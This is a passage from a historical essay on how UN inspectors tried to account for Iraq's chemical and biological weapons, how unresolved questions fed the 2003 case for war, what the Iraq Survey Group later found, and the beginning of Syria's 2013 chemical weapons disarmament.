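The 550 mustard shells were a much smaller matter, since they held only a couple of tonnes of agent. Iraq had declared that it "lost" them shortly after the Gulf War, and gave several explanations over the years. In March 2003 an Iraqi commission told UNMOVIC that the earlier accounts had used approximate numbers, so the gap might be a bookkeeping error.

A counting error is a plausible explanation for the 550 missing shells. UNSCOM counted 12,792 of the roughly 13,000 other mustard shells Iraq had declared, and attributed discrepancies of this sort to the difficulty of counting large piles of weapons. An overcount of 4 per cent in the original inventory would be enough to explain the 550.

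UNSCOM could not drop the question, though, because mustard agent can remain potent for years. Iraq had argued that the agent in the shells would have degraded long ago. In April 1998 inspectors sampled some of the dozen shells they had recovered at an old storage site, and the mustard was still 94 to 97 per cent pure. Iraq could have settled the question by producing the missing shells, or original inventories and firing records that explained the number.

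### Anthrax and the yeast extract

Iraq declared that it had made 8,445 litres of anthrax, nearly all of it in 1990 at the Al Hakam plant. The plant's annual report supported the figure for 1990, but inspectors had no comparable report for 1989 or 1991. UNSCOM did not attempt a material balance for biological weapons because it had no firm figures for how much Iraq had made or how much it had used or destroyed.

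Instead, it estimated how much anthrax Iraq could have made. Growing the bacteria takes fermenters, which are temperature-controlled tanks, and growth media, which are nutrients. Iraq's fermenters could have produced 22,000 to 39,000 litres, and the growth media UNSCOM could not account for was enough for 15,000 to 25,000. These were upper limits, which Iraq would have reached only by running the tanks at capacity or by turning the missing nutrients into anthrax.

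UNMOVIC looked more closely at the first half of January 1991. Iraq said that all but one of its fermenters had stopped by then. But war was days away, and Iraq was building aircraft spray tanks that UNMOVIC believed were for anthrax. The fermenters could have produced about 7,000 litres in those two weeks, which would have taken about 140 kilograms of yeast extract. Iraq had reported 167 kilograms of the extract lost or stolen.

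The match is weak evidence against Iraq because the 140 kilograms are small compared with the uncertainty in the accounts. Iraq had imported about 43 tonnes of growth media, of which 140 kilograms is a third of 1 per cent, and the inspectors' figures for the total balanced only to within a few per cent. UNMOVIC acknowledged that the amount lay within the margin of uncertainty for yeast extract and thought it was not worth asking Iraq further questions about it.

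Iraq had enough growth media to make more anthrax than it declared, but this did not prove that it had done so, and UNMOVIC relied on other evidence for that. UNSCOM had found traces of anthrax on equipment at a vaccine plant where Iraq admitted making only botulinum toxin. A senior scientist said that the plant's fermenters had run in January 1991 but could not say what was in them. UNMOVIC also had information that it called credible, from a source it did not name, that Iraq had held 7,000 litres more biological agent during the war than it declared.

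UNMOVIC then reasoned that Iraq had moved its bulk anthrax away from Al Hakam before the bombing, and was unlikely to have brought it back to destroy it there in July 1991, when inspectors might arrive at any time. It concluded with a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 litres had not been destroyed and might still exist. The reasoning is sensible until this last step, because UNMOVIC would have had the same evidence if a crew had poured the anthrax away wherever it was stored and told nobody. Fermenter logs for January 1991 could have shown how much Iraq made, but only proof of what happened to it afterwards could have settled whether any remained.

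### VX

VX is a nerve agent so toxic that the head of Iraq's chemical weapons factory compared two tonnes of it, carried by an aircraft, to a medium-sized nuclear bomb. Iraq eventually declared that it had made 3.9 tonnes, 2.4 of them by May 1988 and 1.5 in 1990. It said all the VX had degraded quickly and that it had dumped the last batch in 1991. International experts invited by UNSCOM met in February 1998 and concluded that Iraq could have made as much as 50 to 100 tonnes, though of uncertain quality. Like the anthrax figures, this was an estimate of how much Iraq was able to make.

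Iraq produced four stock lists from December 1990 and January 1991 to show that it had no VX left by the end of 1990. None mentioned VX. UNMOVIC pointed out that they should have, because Iraq admitted that it had the 1.5 tonnes when the lists were made. If the lists left out VX that existed, they could not prove Iraq had no more.

The most important factor was how long Iraq's VX would keep. VX made by the quicker method had to be used within about eight weeks. A slower method gave a purer product that might have lasted for years with a stabiliser, but UNMOVIC doubted that Iraq had made much this way before the Gulf War. It told Iraq that the issue was whether the 1990 batch had been fit to store, not whether Iraq had dumped 1.5 tonnes in the ground. Iraq could have answered with its production and research records, evidence of its decision to abandon the programme and an account of the missing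 precursors.

### Digging, sampling and asking

With so few documents, both sides turned to physical evidence. Iraq said it had blown up its 157 biological bombs (R-400s) at the Al Aziziyah firing range. UNSCOM dug there in 1997 and identified three whole bombs and pieces of about 20 more before the risk of unexploded munitions stopped the work. Iraq began digging again in February 2003. By 3 March it had recovered eight whole bombs, 94 base plates and more than 250 fragments.

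Some of the excavated fragments had the black stripe or epoxy lining that Iraq used for biological R-400 bombs, which supports its claim to have destroyed some of them there. But biological and chemical R-400s have identical-looking base plates, and Iraq had changed its figure for total production from 1,200 to 1,550, so inspectors did not know how many bombs they were looking for. They also had photographs of biological R-400s at an airbase in October 1991, at least two months after Iraq said it had destroyed them all. Digging could establish a minimum number of destroyed bombs, but UNMOVIC thought it unlikely to resolve the remaining uncertainty.

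Soil samples had a similar limit. At the VX dump UNSCOM found a VX breakdown product and a VX stabiliser, and at Al Hakam it found live anthrax where Iraq said it had poured the agent away. Iraq had evidently dumped something at both sites, but the samples could not establish how much. In February 2003 Iraq proposed ways of measuring the quantities of VX and one of its precursors. UNMOVIC agreed to discuss them but doubted that the margin of error would be reasonable. Even an exact figure for the precursor would not have shown what had happened to the chemicals Iraq used to make it.

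Sampling was sometimes better at catching a false statement. Iraq denied ever putting VX into missile warheads, but in 1998 a laboratory found traces of VX breakdown products on warhead remnants. Experts whom UNSCOM convened that October concluded that this contradicted Iraq's declarations. But in a second round of tests, two laboratories found no nerve agent products, and a third found a substance that could also have come from other compounds. Some experts thought these included a detergent.

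Interviews might have helped connect the evidence, since the people who drove the trucks and laid the charges knew where they had gone and when. According to UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003), inspectors asked 28 people for interviews without an Iraqi official in the room. All refused at first, but three had changed their minds by early February. That month Iraq handed over lists of people who had taken part in the secret destruction. Inspectors could have questioned them separately and compared their answers with each other and with old aerial photographs. But Iraq had coached witnesses before, and it was choosing which names to provide. It listed fewer than 132 experts for its entire chemical weapons programme, while UNMOVIC's files listed more than 325 people in research or responsible production jobs at the Muthanna factory alone.

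### What "unaccounted for" means

An item is unaccounted for when inspectors lack the evidence to say what happened to it. It may be in a warehouse, but it may also have leaked, burned or been used in battle, or it may never have existed and be the result of a rounding error. UNMOVIC wrote that most of its questions were open because Iraq's account lacked convincing support, and only a few because other evidence contradicted that account. It usually concluded that it could not rule out that weapons remained, a much weaker finding than its presumption about anthrax. Several governments nevertheless treated the unaccounted-for items as stockpiles.

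Any weapons that had survived might no longer work. Iraq's sarin typically fell below 40 per cent purity, the minimum Iraq set for filling munitions, within 3 to 12 months. UNMOVIC therefore thought any missing sarin weapons were unlikely to be usable in 2003, but it thought missing mustard shells probably would be.

Some of what Iraq had not accounted for did turn up. UNMOVIC thought the empty rocket warheads found in early 2003 could mean that Iraq had no complete inventory of them. If so, even an honest official could not have promised that nothing was left.

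In August 1998 Iraq tried to turn the missing evidence to its advantage by demanding that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still had banned items or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM refused, arguing that serious mistakes would be likely because Iraq controlled the most important information.

UNMOVIC could not calculate what was missing by subtraction for the years after inspectors left in 1998. Iraq declared that it had made nothing banned in that period, so UNMOVIC had no opening figure and no stocks to trace. It had to look for signs of new work instead, so it asked for the employment records of weapons scientists and the names of foreign suppliers. In almost 500 cases, Iraq had not properly identified the supplier of imported missile-related goods. Better answers would have made secret production seem less likely, but UNMOVIC accepted that they might not bring full certainty.

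### Why the nuclear file was easier

Iraq had lied about its nuclear programme too, but the IAEA came closer to an answer there, mainly because a nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and comparatively easy to measure. Iraq's main stock of bomb-usable uranium was fuel that foreign governments had supplied for its research reactors, and the IAEA had kept records of it since before the Gulf War. Inspectors could check the fuel against those records, and by early 1994 the IAEA had removed it from the country. To make more, Iraq would have needed specialised enrichment equipment and a plant to run it in, and such plants tend to leave traces of uranium that inspectors can detect.

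Imported missiles were also fairly easy to trace because they are large and inspectors can count them one by one. UNSCOM was satisfied that it had accounted for 817 of the 819 Scuds Iraq had bought, although UNMOVIC later questioned Iraq's explanation for 14 of them.

Anthrax grows from a small seed culture, in tanks that also make vaccines, beer or yoghurt. UNMOVIC found no bottleneck that would have stopped Iraq from producing it again on its pre-1991 scale, so an error of 140 kilograms in the yeast extract accounts meant that Iraq could have made 7,000 litres of anthrax. For mustard gas, Iraq had its own ethylene, sulphur and chlorine, though it would have had to convert or build a plant. The IAEA's file also had gaps, including missing papers on weapon design and questions about foreign help, but these mattered less while Iraq had neither the uranium for a bomb nor a working plant to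 enrich it.

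## How did open questions become a case for war, and what was found afterwards?

In the months before the invasion, the American and British governments said that Iraq had failed to prove it had disarmed, which was true and hardly disputed on the Security Council. They also said that Iraq still had chemical and biological weapons. The inspectors never made that claim, and it turned out to be false apart from a few leftover weapons.

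The two accusations are easy to confuse because a country that is hiding weapons cannot prove that it has none, and neither can a country that has destroyed both its weapons and its records.

### The declaration of December 2002

Iraq's declaration of 7 December 2002 was its best chance to supply the missing evidence. Blix assessed it for the Council on 27 January 2003, in a statement that Al-Bab, a website about the Arab world, prints in full. He said the declaration contained a good deal of new material on missiles and biotechnology covering the period since 1998. But most of its 12,000 pages reprinted earlier documents, and he saw no new evidence that would settle the questions UNSCOM had left open, which Iraq had known about since early 1999.

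Iraqi officials said they had no more documents to give. Blix did not believe them, because a government with such a large bureaucracy should still have had budgets, requests for funds, letters of credit, and reports on production and losses. When UNMOVIC asked for specific documents, Iraq produced only one that was new, a 193-page ledger of imports from 1983 to 1990.

One omission from Iraq's new declaration looked deliberate. In 1999 Iraq had given a UN panel a table showing that it had imported about 650 kilograms of bacterial growth media, enough to produce about 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax. The declaration included the same submission, but with the table removed and the pages renumbered. Omitting a figure that the UN already had could hardly have helped Iraq, whether or not it had any anthrax, but it gave the inspectors another reason to distrust the rest of the declaration.

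Blix said that day that Iraq appeared not to have genuinely accepted disarmament, "not even today", and contrasted it with South Africa, which had chosen to give up its nuclear weapons and welcomed inspectors. But he also told the Council that UNMOVIC presumed neither that Iraq possessed banned weapons nor that it had none. Iraqi officials wanted him to presume them innocent until someone produced evidence against them, and he refused.

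### Powell's speech

Colin Powell presented the American case to the Council on 5 February. In the White House transcript, *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council* (2003), he starts from the point that the Council had put the burden of proof on Iraq, and that "inspectors are inspectors; they are not detectives." He said the December declaration was an early test of Iraq's honesty and that Iraq had failed it. Up to this point his argument was a fair reading of the resolutions, and Blix had said much the same.

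When he came to chemical weapons, Powell went within a few minutes from saying that Iraq had not accounted for them to saying that it still had them. He listed what was unaccounted for, including 550 mustard shells, 30,000 empty munitions and the 6,500 bombs from the war with Iran. He said the United States had evidence that these weapons had existed, but none from Iraq that they were gone. Then he gave a "conservative estimate" that Iraq had between 100 and 500 tons of chemical agent, and a moment later he said, "Saddam Hussein has chemical weapons."

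The list of missing items could not show that weapons existed in 2003. The bombs, for example, were only a discrepancy between two Iraqi accounts. Powell needed other evidence, and he believed he had it in intercepted conversations, satellite photographs and defectors' reports.

But much of this evidence was also about things that were missing. Powell showed two photographs of bunkers at Taji, a munitions depot. He said a decontamination truck and a guard post in the earlier one showed that the bunkers held chemical weapons. In the later one, the truck was gone, the bunkers were clean and UN inspectors were arriving. He took this to mean that Iraq had emptied the bunkers before the inspectors arrived, perhaps after a tip-off.

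Powell also played a recording from 30 January in which a Republican Guard officer ordered another to clean out scrap and abandoned areas and "make sure there is nothing there". Ten days earlier, after inspectors found 12 empty chemical warheads, Iraq had promised to look for more, and the order may have been part of that search. Powell acknowledged that the message could have shown the inspectors that Iraq was looking, but the officer had also said to destroy it afterwards, and Powell took that as proof that Iraq was hiding something. The instruction was suspicious, but an army might also give it if it was afraid of finding something embarrassing, as the Iraqi army had reason to be.

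Powell then argued that Iraq had built its chemical industry to look civilian even to experts, so inspections would probably find nothing. On this reasoning, no inspection could help Iraq, because even finding no weapons would mean that Iraq had hidden them well.

Some supporters of the speech thought Powell did not need to show that Iraq had weapons. *Powell's U.N. Speech* (Phillips, 2003), a commentary published the day he gave it by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, conceded that there was no "smoking gun" but argued that Powell only had to prove that Iraq was not cooperating. That was a defensible reading of Resolution 1441. But Powell did not rely on non-cooperation alone, and it would probably have been much harder to win public support for a war over incomplete documents and reluctant witnesses.

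Iraq told the UN in a written reply, published by the UN information service ReliefWeb, that Powell's accusations were "not based on evidence" and that nobody could conceal the production of such weapons. Iraq had little credibility on this point because it had concealed its biological weapons programme from inspectors for four years.

### What inspectors could check

Inspectors were able to examine several of Powell's claims before the war. They reported on them at the Council's meetings of 14 February and 7 March:

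| Subject | Powell, 5 February | Inspectors, by 7 March |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Iraq has 100 to 500 tons of agent | No weapons found except a few empty munitions |
| Mobile biological weapons factories | At least seven, on perhaps 18 trucks | Only food-testing laboratories, workshops and seed-processing equipment |
| Munitions depot at Taji | Iraq cleared the bunkers before inspectors came | The photographs were several weeks apart, and the movement could have been routine |
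| Aluminium tubes | Most US experts think they are for enriching uranium | Probably for ordinary rockets |
| Al Samoud 2 missile | Exceeds the permitted range | Agreed, and Iraq began destroying them |

In *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, Blix (2003) said that UNMOVIC had carried out more than 400 inspections at more than 300 sites, all without notice, and had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew of any of them in advance. UNMOVIC's laboratory results so far were consistent with Iraq's declarations. He warned that "one must not jump to the conclusion" that the 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent Powell had mentioned existed, though he did not exclude the possibility.

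Foreign intelligence agencies were telling the inspectors where to look, but the results were poor. One tip led to a private house containing documents about enriching uranium with lasers. Others led to places with nothing banned, or with conventional munitions, which showed that Iraq also moved ordinary weapons around. In March Blix told the Council that he would rather have twice as much good information about sites than twice as many inspectors. Three hundred sites are a small part of a country the size of Iraq, and inspectors could easily have missed a few trucks, but if the agencies had known as much as Powell said they did, their tips should have been better.

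The nuclear claims were the easiest to test. Powell had argued that Iraq's aluminium tubes were made to a far higher precision than rockets needed, and that the specifications kept getting stricter. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, answered him in a speech on 7 March (*Weapons Inspectors' Briefing on Iraq, UN Security Council, March 7*). Iraqi engineers had set the original specifications before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets. Their copies did not work well, and successive committees changed the specifications. Iraq had kept the designs, purchase records and committee minutes, which the IAEA checked against samples and interviews. The IAEA concluded that the tubes were probably not meant for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and that Iraq would have had great difficulty adapting them.

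The IAEA also examined letters that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. It compared their format, contents and signatures with genuine correspondence from Niger's government and found that they were not authentic. After 218 inspections at 141 sites, ElBaradei reported no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme.

Powell replied that the IAEA had nearly cleared Iraq in 1991 too, days before the discovery of a large secret programme. That was a good reason for caution, and ElBaradei promised to keep investigating. But in 2003, besides finding nothing, the IAEA had an innocent explanation for the tubes, supported by Iraq's own records. Iraq could offer nothing comparable for the anthrax and nerve agent that it said it had poured away in 1991.

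### The Al Samoud 2

Iraq had declared the Al Samoud 2 missile and claimed that its range was within the 150-kilometre limit, although one had flown 183 kilometres in a test. In February a panel of international experts concluded unanimously that the missile could exceed the limit. Iraq objected at first but gave way, and by 7 March it had destroyed 34 of the missiles under supervision, along with two warheads, a launcher and five engines. "We are not watching the breaking of toothpicks," Blix told the Council. He called it the first substantial disarmament since the mid-1990s.

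Governments drew opposite conclusions from it. Dominique de Villepin, the French foreign minister, saw proof that inspections worked. Jack Straw, the British foreign secretary, pointed out that Iraq had declared 231 imported engines but had imported 380. He thought Iraq was giving up one kind of weapon to distract the Council from the other open questions. Powell complained that nobody knew how many missiles there were in total.

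Straw may have been right about the motive, but if Iraq had no anthrax left, it could not make a similar gesture with that.

### The case for more time

Blix reported on 7 March that Iraq had become noticeably more helpful since the end of January. It was digging up destroyed bombs and naming witnesses. Ten of the 38 people UNMOVIC had asked to interview privately had agreed to its terms, seven of them in the previous week. Blix would not call this the "immediate" cooperation that Resolution 1441 demanded, because it had come three or four months late. He said that resolving the main remaining questions would take "not years, nor weeks, but months".

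China, France, Germany and Russia wanted to give him those months. None of them claimed that Iraq had fully complied, and Joschka Fischer, the German foreign minister, said that it had not. They argued that inspections were now reducing the uncertainty, and that a war was not worth fighting while this continued. De Villepin proposed that the inspectors rank the remaining tasks, report every three weeks and work to a deadline shorter than the 120 days in Resolution 1284. Fischer wanted a deadline for each open question. Igor Ivanov, the Russian foreign minister, asked for tasks that Iraq could carry out, and stressed that monitoring would continue after Iraq had finished them.

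Straw reasonably replied that Iraq was cooperating because more than 200,000 American and British troops were waiting nearby. De Villepin and Ivanov both accepted that the troops had helped. Keeping an army of that size waiting was expensive, and Iraq might have stopped cooperating if the troops had gone home. Powell recalled that Iraq had also promised full cooperation under threat in early 1998, and that inspectors had left nine months later having achieved little.

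Straw's other argument was weaker. He said Iraq did not need more time because it already knew the answers, and "the truth takes only seconds to tell". But Iraq had already said that it had no weapons, and nobody was going to believe it without evidence. If the statement was true, gathering that evidence would take months.

Powell made a similar mistake. He said that if Iraq wanted to disarm, it would present its mobile biological units, and inspectors would not have to search for them or for "underground facilities that we know exist". He warned the Council not to let Iraq shift the burden of proof onto the inspectors. But he was asking for more than proof, because Iraq could hand over these units and facilities only if it had them.

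Britain, Spain and the United States proposed a resolution to give Iraq a short final deadline. De Villepin said France would not let the Council authorise the automatic use of force, and the three governments dropped the draft without a vote. The invasion began less than two weeks after the meeting.

### What the Iraq Survey Group found

In June 2003, with American forces in control of Iraq and no stockpile yet found, Blix gave the Council his last report before retiring. According to UN News' *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq’s weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (2003), he said his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its weapons programmes. He repeated that it was wrong to infer that something exists "just because it is unaccounted for", but said that without an account from the Iraqis, other countries could have no confidence that the programmes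 were over.

By then the Iraq Survey Group had started its own search, which its head, Duelfer, describes in *The Iraq Survey Group and the Search for WMD*. The search lasted from May 2003 to September 2004, and the group had advantages that no UN inspector had had. Its experts could go anywhere in the occupied country, and the former government's leaders were in prison. Interrogators questioned them at length and gave some of them written "homework", and analysts checked the answers against captured documents and other witnesses. One man debriefed Saddam over several months.

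The group's first head, David Kay, reported in October 2003 that it had found remnants of old programmes and a secret network of laboratories with equipment suitable for chemical and biological weapons research. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, he had found no weapons and no evidence of programmes still under way. Kay resigned in January 2004, and Charles Duelfer took over.

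Duelfer's final report confirmed most of what Iraq had said about its weapons since 1995. The Iraq Survey Group judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, and it saw no credible sign that Iraq had made chemical munitions since. It also found no evidence that Iraq had kept any Scud-type missiles after 1991, although Powell had said Iraq might still have a few dozen.

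The search was not biased towards this answer. The CIA had appointed Duelfer, and he told the Senate that he had expected to find more. PBS (2004) reports that he also called Iraq's readmission of inspectors a "key indicator" that it had no large stockpiles. That inference is less convincing, because Iraq had also let inspectors in during 1991 while it was hiding a great deal.

The group did, however, find a small number of old, abandoned chemical munitions, and Duelfer thought there was a small possibility that other weapons remained, as Britain's official Iraq Inquiry notes. Iraq is therefore best described as having largely disarmed.

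Duelfer was also careful about how much a failed search can prove. In his introduction to the Duelfer report, formally the *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq’s WMD* (2004), he suggests that when his team "found no evidence", it might be more accurate to say they recognised none. Still, his team could question the people who had hidden and destroyed the weapons once those people had lost power, whereas Blix's inspectors had to question them while Saddam could still have them killed.

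### From weapons to intentions

The Duelfer report also concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons programmes once sanctions ended. The best physical evidence concerned missiles. According to the findings published with *Regime Strategic Intent*, Iraq had plans or designs for three ballistic missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 kilometres and for a cruise missile with a range of 1,000 kilometres. None reached production. The group found no written plan for chemical or nuclear weapons, so it relied mainly on what officials thought Saddam wanted.

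Duelfer did not think the lack of a written plan counted for or against the conclusion, since Saddam often ruled through hints that his ministers had to interpret. This resembles the reasoning that had gone wrong before the war, because a search that finds nothing does not weaken the suspicion. But Duelfer was more cautious than Powell, because he did not treat the lack of documents as evidence that a plan existed.

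The American government stressed the finding about intentions. On 7 October 2004 the White House's *Global Message* (2004) summed up the report by saying that Saddam had kept "the intent and capability" for banned weapons and had been in material breach of UN resolutions. It no longer claimed that he had possessed stockpiles. Vice President Dick Cheney said the same day that Saddam had "every intention" of returning to weapons work as soon as sanctions ended.

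According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.N. officials say report ignored plans to monitor Iraqi weapons*, a Yale University expert on the inspections objected that the end of sanctions would not have left Iraq free to rearm. Resolution 687 and later resolutions provided for continued monitoring. It is hard to know how well this monitoring would have worked, since Iraq had kept inspectors out from 1998 to 2002 and might have done so again. But Saddam's hopes for the future did not show that he was a threat in March 2003, and invasion was not the only way to frustrate them.

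Jim Walsh, a security expert at Harvard, said in the Christian Science Monitor's *A final take on Iraqi WMD* that inspections had "worked as well as you would have wanted them to work". He was right in one sense, because fear of the inspectors had led Saddam to destroy his hidden weapons in 1991. But the inspections were also meant to convince other governments that the weapons were gone, and they did not convince the United States and Britain.

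### Why the intelligence agencies were wrong

The American and British governments both set up inquiries into the intelligence. In the United States, a commission led by Laurence Silberman, a federal judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, reported in March 2005. It concluded that the intelligence agencies had been wrong in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons. It attributed much of the error to analysts' assumption that Iraq, which had hidden weapons before, was still doing so. When analysts found little evidence of weapons, they took this as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding them. In effect, they believed that Iraq had weapons unless someone could prove that it did not.

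This misused the burden of proof. The Security Council had good reasons to put the burden on Iraq, but doing so did not make any claim about Iraq's weapons more likely to be true. Iraq's poor records were a reasonable basis for keeping sanctions in place, but not for concluding that it had 100 tons of nerve agent and mustard.

Bad sources also did a lot of damage. Powell's main witness to the mobile biological factories was an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had made the story up. The Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled another of Powell's four sources on the subject a fabricator months before the speech, but the people preparing it did not receive the warning. The commission also criticised the use of satellite pictures of tanker trucks at munitions depots. Analysts thought chemical weapons activity had increased in 2002, but they were also receiving more pictures.

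In Britain, a review led by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, reported in July 2004. British analysts had underestimated Iraq's programmes before the 1991 war, and the reviewers thought the analysts had overreacted to that mistake. Because the analysts were anxious not to repeat it, their worst-case estimates risked losing their caveats and becoming the accepted view. The reviewers were also surprised that nobody had re-examined the intelligence in early 2003, as one inspection after another found nothing.

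The Iraq Inquiry, led by Sir John Chilcot, reported in 2016 that neither the intelligence chiefs nor the policymakers had ever properly examined the possibility that Iraq had no banned weapons left. It also judged that Britain had joined the invasion before the peaceful options for disarming Iraq had run out.

The American political scientist Robert Jervis was more sympathetic to the analysts. In his book *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), he argued that their conclusion was wrong but reasonable, since Saddam's behaviour made more sense if he was hiding something. Jervis thought better methods would have made them less certain, but would probably not have led them to conclude that Iraq had disarmed. His argument is persuasive for the autumn of 2002, when inspectors had been away for almost four years, but less so for March 2003, after inspectors had followed up the agencies' own tips and found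 very little, and the IAEA had explained the tubes.

### Would better proof have prevented the war?

Historians still dispute whether the American government went to war because of Iraq's weapons. If it did not, Iraq's failure to prove that it had disarmed cannot have caused the war. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb, 2023) divides these historians into two schools. The security school, led by the historian Melvyn Leffler, holds that after the attacks of 11 September 2001 President Bush and his advisers feared that Iraq would use its weapons or pass them to terrorists. The hegemony school, to which the political scientist Ahsan Butt belongs, holds that they mainly wanted to preserve American dominance and that the weapons were a pretext. Some of its members think the aim was to spread democracy, and others think it was to frighten potential rivals.

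Both schools can cite insiders. Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, wrote that she could not have forgiven herself if there had been another attack. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, doubted that the weapons were the main cause of the war and called them "the public face put on it". Each had a record to defend, since Rice had supported the war and Tenet's agency had supplied the faulty intelligence.

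The date of the decision to go to war matters more for Iraq's chances of avoiding it. Leffler thinks that Bush sent the inspectors back in a sincere attempt to avoid war and made up his mind only in January 2003. Richard Haass, who worked in Powell's State Department, puts the decision in July 2002, four months before the inspectors returned. Michael Mazarr, another scholar of the war, argues that by December 2001 the administration had irrevocably committed itself to Saddam's downfall, though it had not formally decided to invade. Stieb mostly agrees with Mazarr, and thinks Bush's team set the standard for successful inspections so high that failure was almost certain.

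If Leffler is right, a full and documented declaration in December 2002 could have prevented the war, whereas if Butt is right, nothing Iraq did could have. A third possibility, though speculative, is that convincing evidence of disarmament could have prevented the war whatever Bush's motives, even if he had already decided to invade. He wanted allies and public support, and had gone to the UN partly because Powell and Tony Blair, the British prime minister, pressed him to. Such evidence would have made it much harder for Blair to join him, and might have made the political damage of going to war too great.

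It is clearer that the unanswered questions were not enough to cause a war by themselves. UNSCOM had listed most of them in January 1999, and the United States did not invade then. Over the next four years, the evidence about Iraq's weapons changed much less than America's willingness to tolerate the uncertainty. Stieb notes that few scholars of either school can imagine the invasion without the attacks of 11 September, and Duelfer wrote that without them Saddam might well still have been in power. Iraq had no part in those attacks. But it could not account for its old weapons, so it had no convincing answer when the American government decided the risk was no longer acceptable.

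## What was certified when Syria's stockpile was destroyed?

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area on the edge of Damascus. The United States put the death toll at 1,429, including at least 426 children, a figure the chairman quoted at the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's hearing *The Authorization of the Use of Force in Syria* (2013). Human rights groups counted fewer than 1,000 dead, according to PBS. President Obama had said a year earlier that using chemical weapons in Syria would cross a "red line", and many people now expected him to order air strikes.

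Obama had little support for a strike on Syria. *Red Line Redux*, by the Century Foundation, an American think tank, reports that the British parliament voted against taking part and that a Reuters poll found 60 per cent of Americans opposed to a strike and 9 per cent in favour. The Pentagon estimated that bombing could destroy only 25 to 30 per cent of Syria's chemical arsenal. On 31 August Obama asked Congress for approval, which the House of Representatives seemed very unlikely to give.

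On 9 September a reporter in London asked John Kerry, the US Secretary of State, whether Assad could do anything to avoid an attack. Kerry replied that Assad could hand over "every single bit" of his chemical weapons within a week and allow "a full and total accounting". He added that Assad was not about to do so and that "it can't be done, obviously". According to The Forward's *Kerry Exploring Russian Proposal That Assad Surrender Chemical Weapons*, Kerry immediately made clear that this was not a serious offer. Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, phoned him within an hour and a half to suggest that they try it. Obama and President Putin had already discussed the idea. Five days later the United States and Russia had an agreement, and Obama called off the strikes.

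The threat of strikes also explains why the process moved so quickly. Assad proposed to start handing over data a month after signing the Chemical Weapons Convention, as new members normally do. WBUR's *Kerry Rejects Assad's 30-Day Timetable* (2013) reports that Kerry refused, saying that there was "nothing standard about this process" because Assad had used the weapons. Syria handed over its first list on 19 September. The OPCW set deadlines for Syria and also told its own inspectors to start work by 1 October and to visit every facility on Syria's list within 30 days of the decision. It recorded that these terms set no precedent for other countries.

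### What Syria declared

Syria submitted its formal declaration on 23 October, four days early. It apparently ran to 714 pages, most of them confidential, but the OPCW's Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, published the totals. The Trench's *Syria's CW declaration*, an analysis on a blog about chemical disarmament, breaks them down:

| Declared by October 2013 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Category 1 chemicals (nerve agents, mustard and their most closely controlled precursors) | about 1,000 tonnes |
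| Category 2 chemicals (all others) | about 290 tonnes |
| Unfilled munitions | about 1,230 |
| Production plants, including fixed filling plants | 18 |
| Storage facilities | 12 |
| Mobile filling units | 8 |
| Other facilities | 3 |

The 41 facilities were at 23 sites. The OPCW later put the weight of the chemicals at 1,328 tonnes, in *Disposal of effluents from neutralised Syrian chemical weapons completed*. Much of this was ingredients rather than ready-made poison. Syria stored the ingredients of sarin separately, to be mixed before use, and one of them is isopropyl alcohol, a common industrial chemical. According to The Trench, most or all of the Category 2 material was understood to be this alcohol.

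Syria also reported two cylinders that it said belonged to somebody else. Paul Walker, a chemical weapons expert at the environmental group Green Cross, later said that they contained sarin and that Syria claimed to have found them in former rebel territory.

At the time there were some reasons to think the declaration was honest. Syria declared roughly a third more than the 1,000 or so tonnes that outside experts had expected. American newspapers reported that intelligence agencies knew of at least 45 sites, while Syria declared 23, but The Trench pointed out that those 23 sites contained 41 facilities, which could explain most of the difference. Syria had even declared too many facilities at first. Its September list had 43, but it counted one plant twice and included a storage site that inspectors found empty.

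None of this was strong evidence that the declaration was complete. A total above the outside estimate may only mean that the estimate was too low. The numbers 41 and 45 are close, but only someone with access to the confidential pages could check whether they referred to the same places.

OPCW experts also went to Damascus in early October and helped Syrian officials prepare the declaration, according to *Lessons Learned from the OPCW Mission in Syria* (Trapp, 2015), a review that the OPCW commissioned. This made sense because Syria had just joined the treaty and had a month to produce hundreds of technical pages. But the experts could help describe only what the officials had chosen to mention.

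### Removing an arsenal during a war

The OPCW had spent sixteen years on routine inspections in peaceful countries. According to Trapp, it started work in Syria with much of the information it needed missing, incomplete or uncertain. It formed a Joint Mission with the United Nations. In late October the mission had 26 OPCW experts and 50 UN staff, who flew to Beirut and drove to Damascus. Everyone the OPCW sent into Syria had volunteered.

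The first job was to disable the equipment for making chemicals and filling munitions, so that Syria could not add to its stock while inspectors dealt with what it already had. By late October they had reached 21 of the 23 sites, but fighting kept them from the other two. The Trench reported that Syria had apparently already moved the equipment from one of these. Inspectors identified that equipment elsewhere and watched it being destroyed, but they had not yet confirmed that the original site was empty.

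Syrian forces then brought the chemicals to the port of Latakia, where Danish and Norwegian cargo ships collected them and carried them out of the country, protected by warships from several countries, including China, Russia and Britain. The first shipment left late, in January 2014. By April slightly more than half of the stock had gone, and by the end of that month about 92 per cent. The remaining 100 tonnes or so took another two months, and the Danish ship *Ark Futura* loaded the last of them on 23 June.

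German foreign minister Frank-Walter Steinmeier said this was nearly six months later than planned, according to the Arms Control Association. An AFP report in The Jordan Times blamed both the war and stalling by Assad's government for the delay. Üzümcü, however, said that Syria's cooperation had been "commensurate with the requirements".

Several countries then shared the work of destruction:

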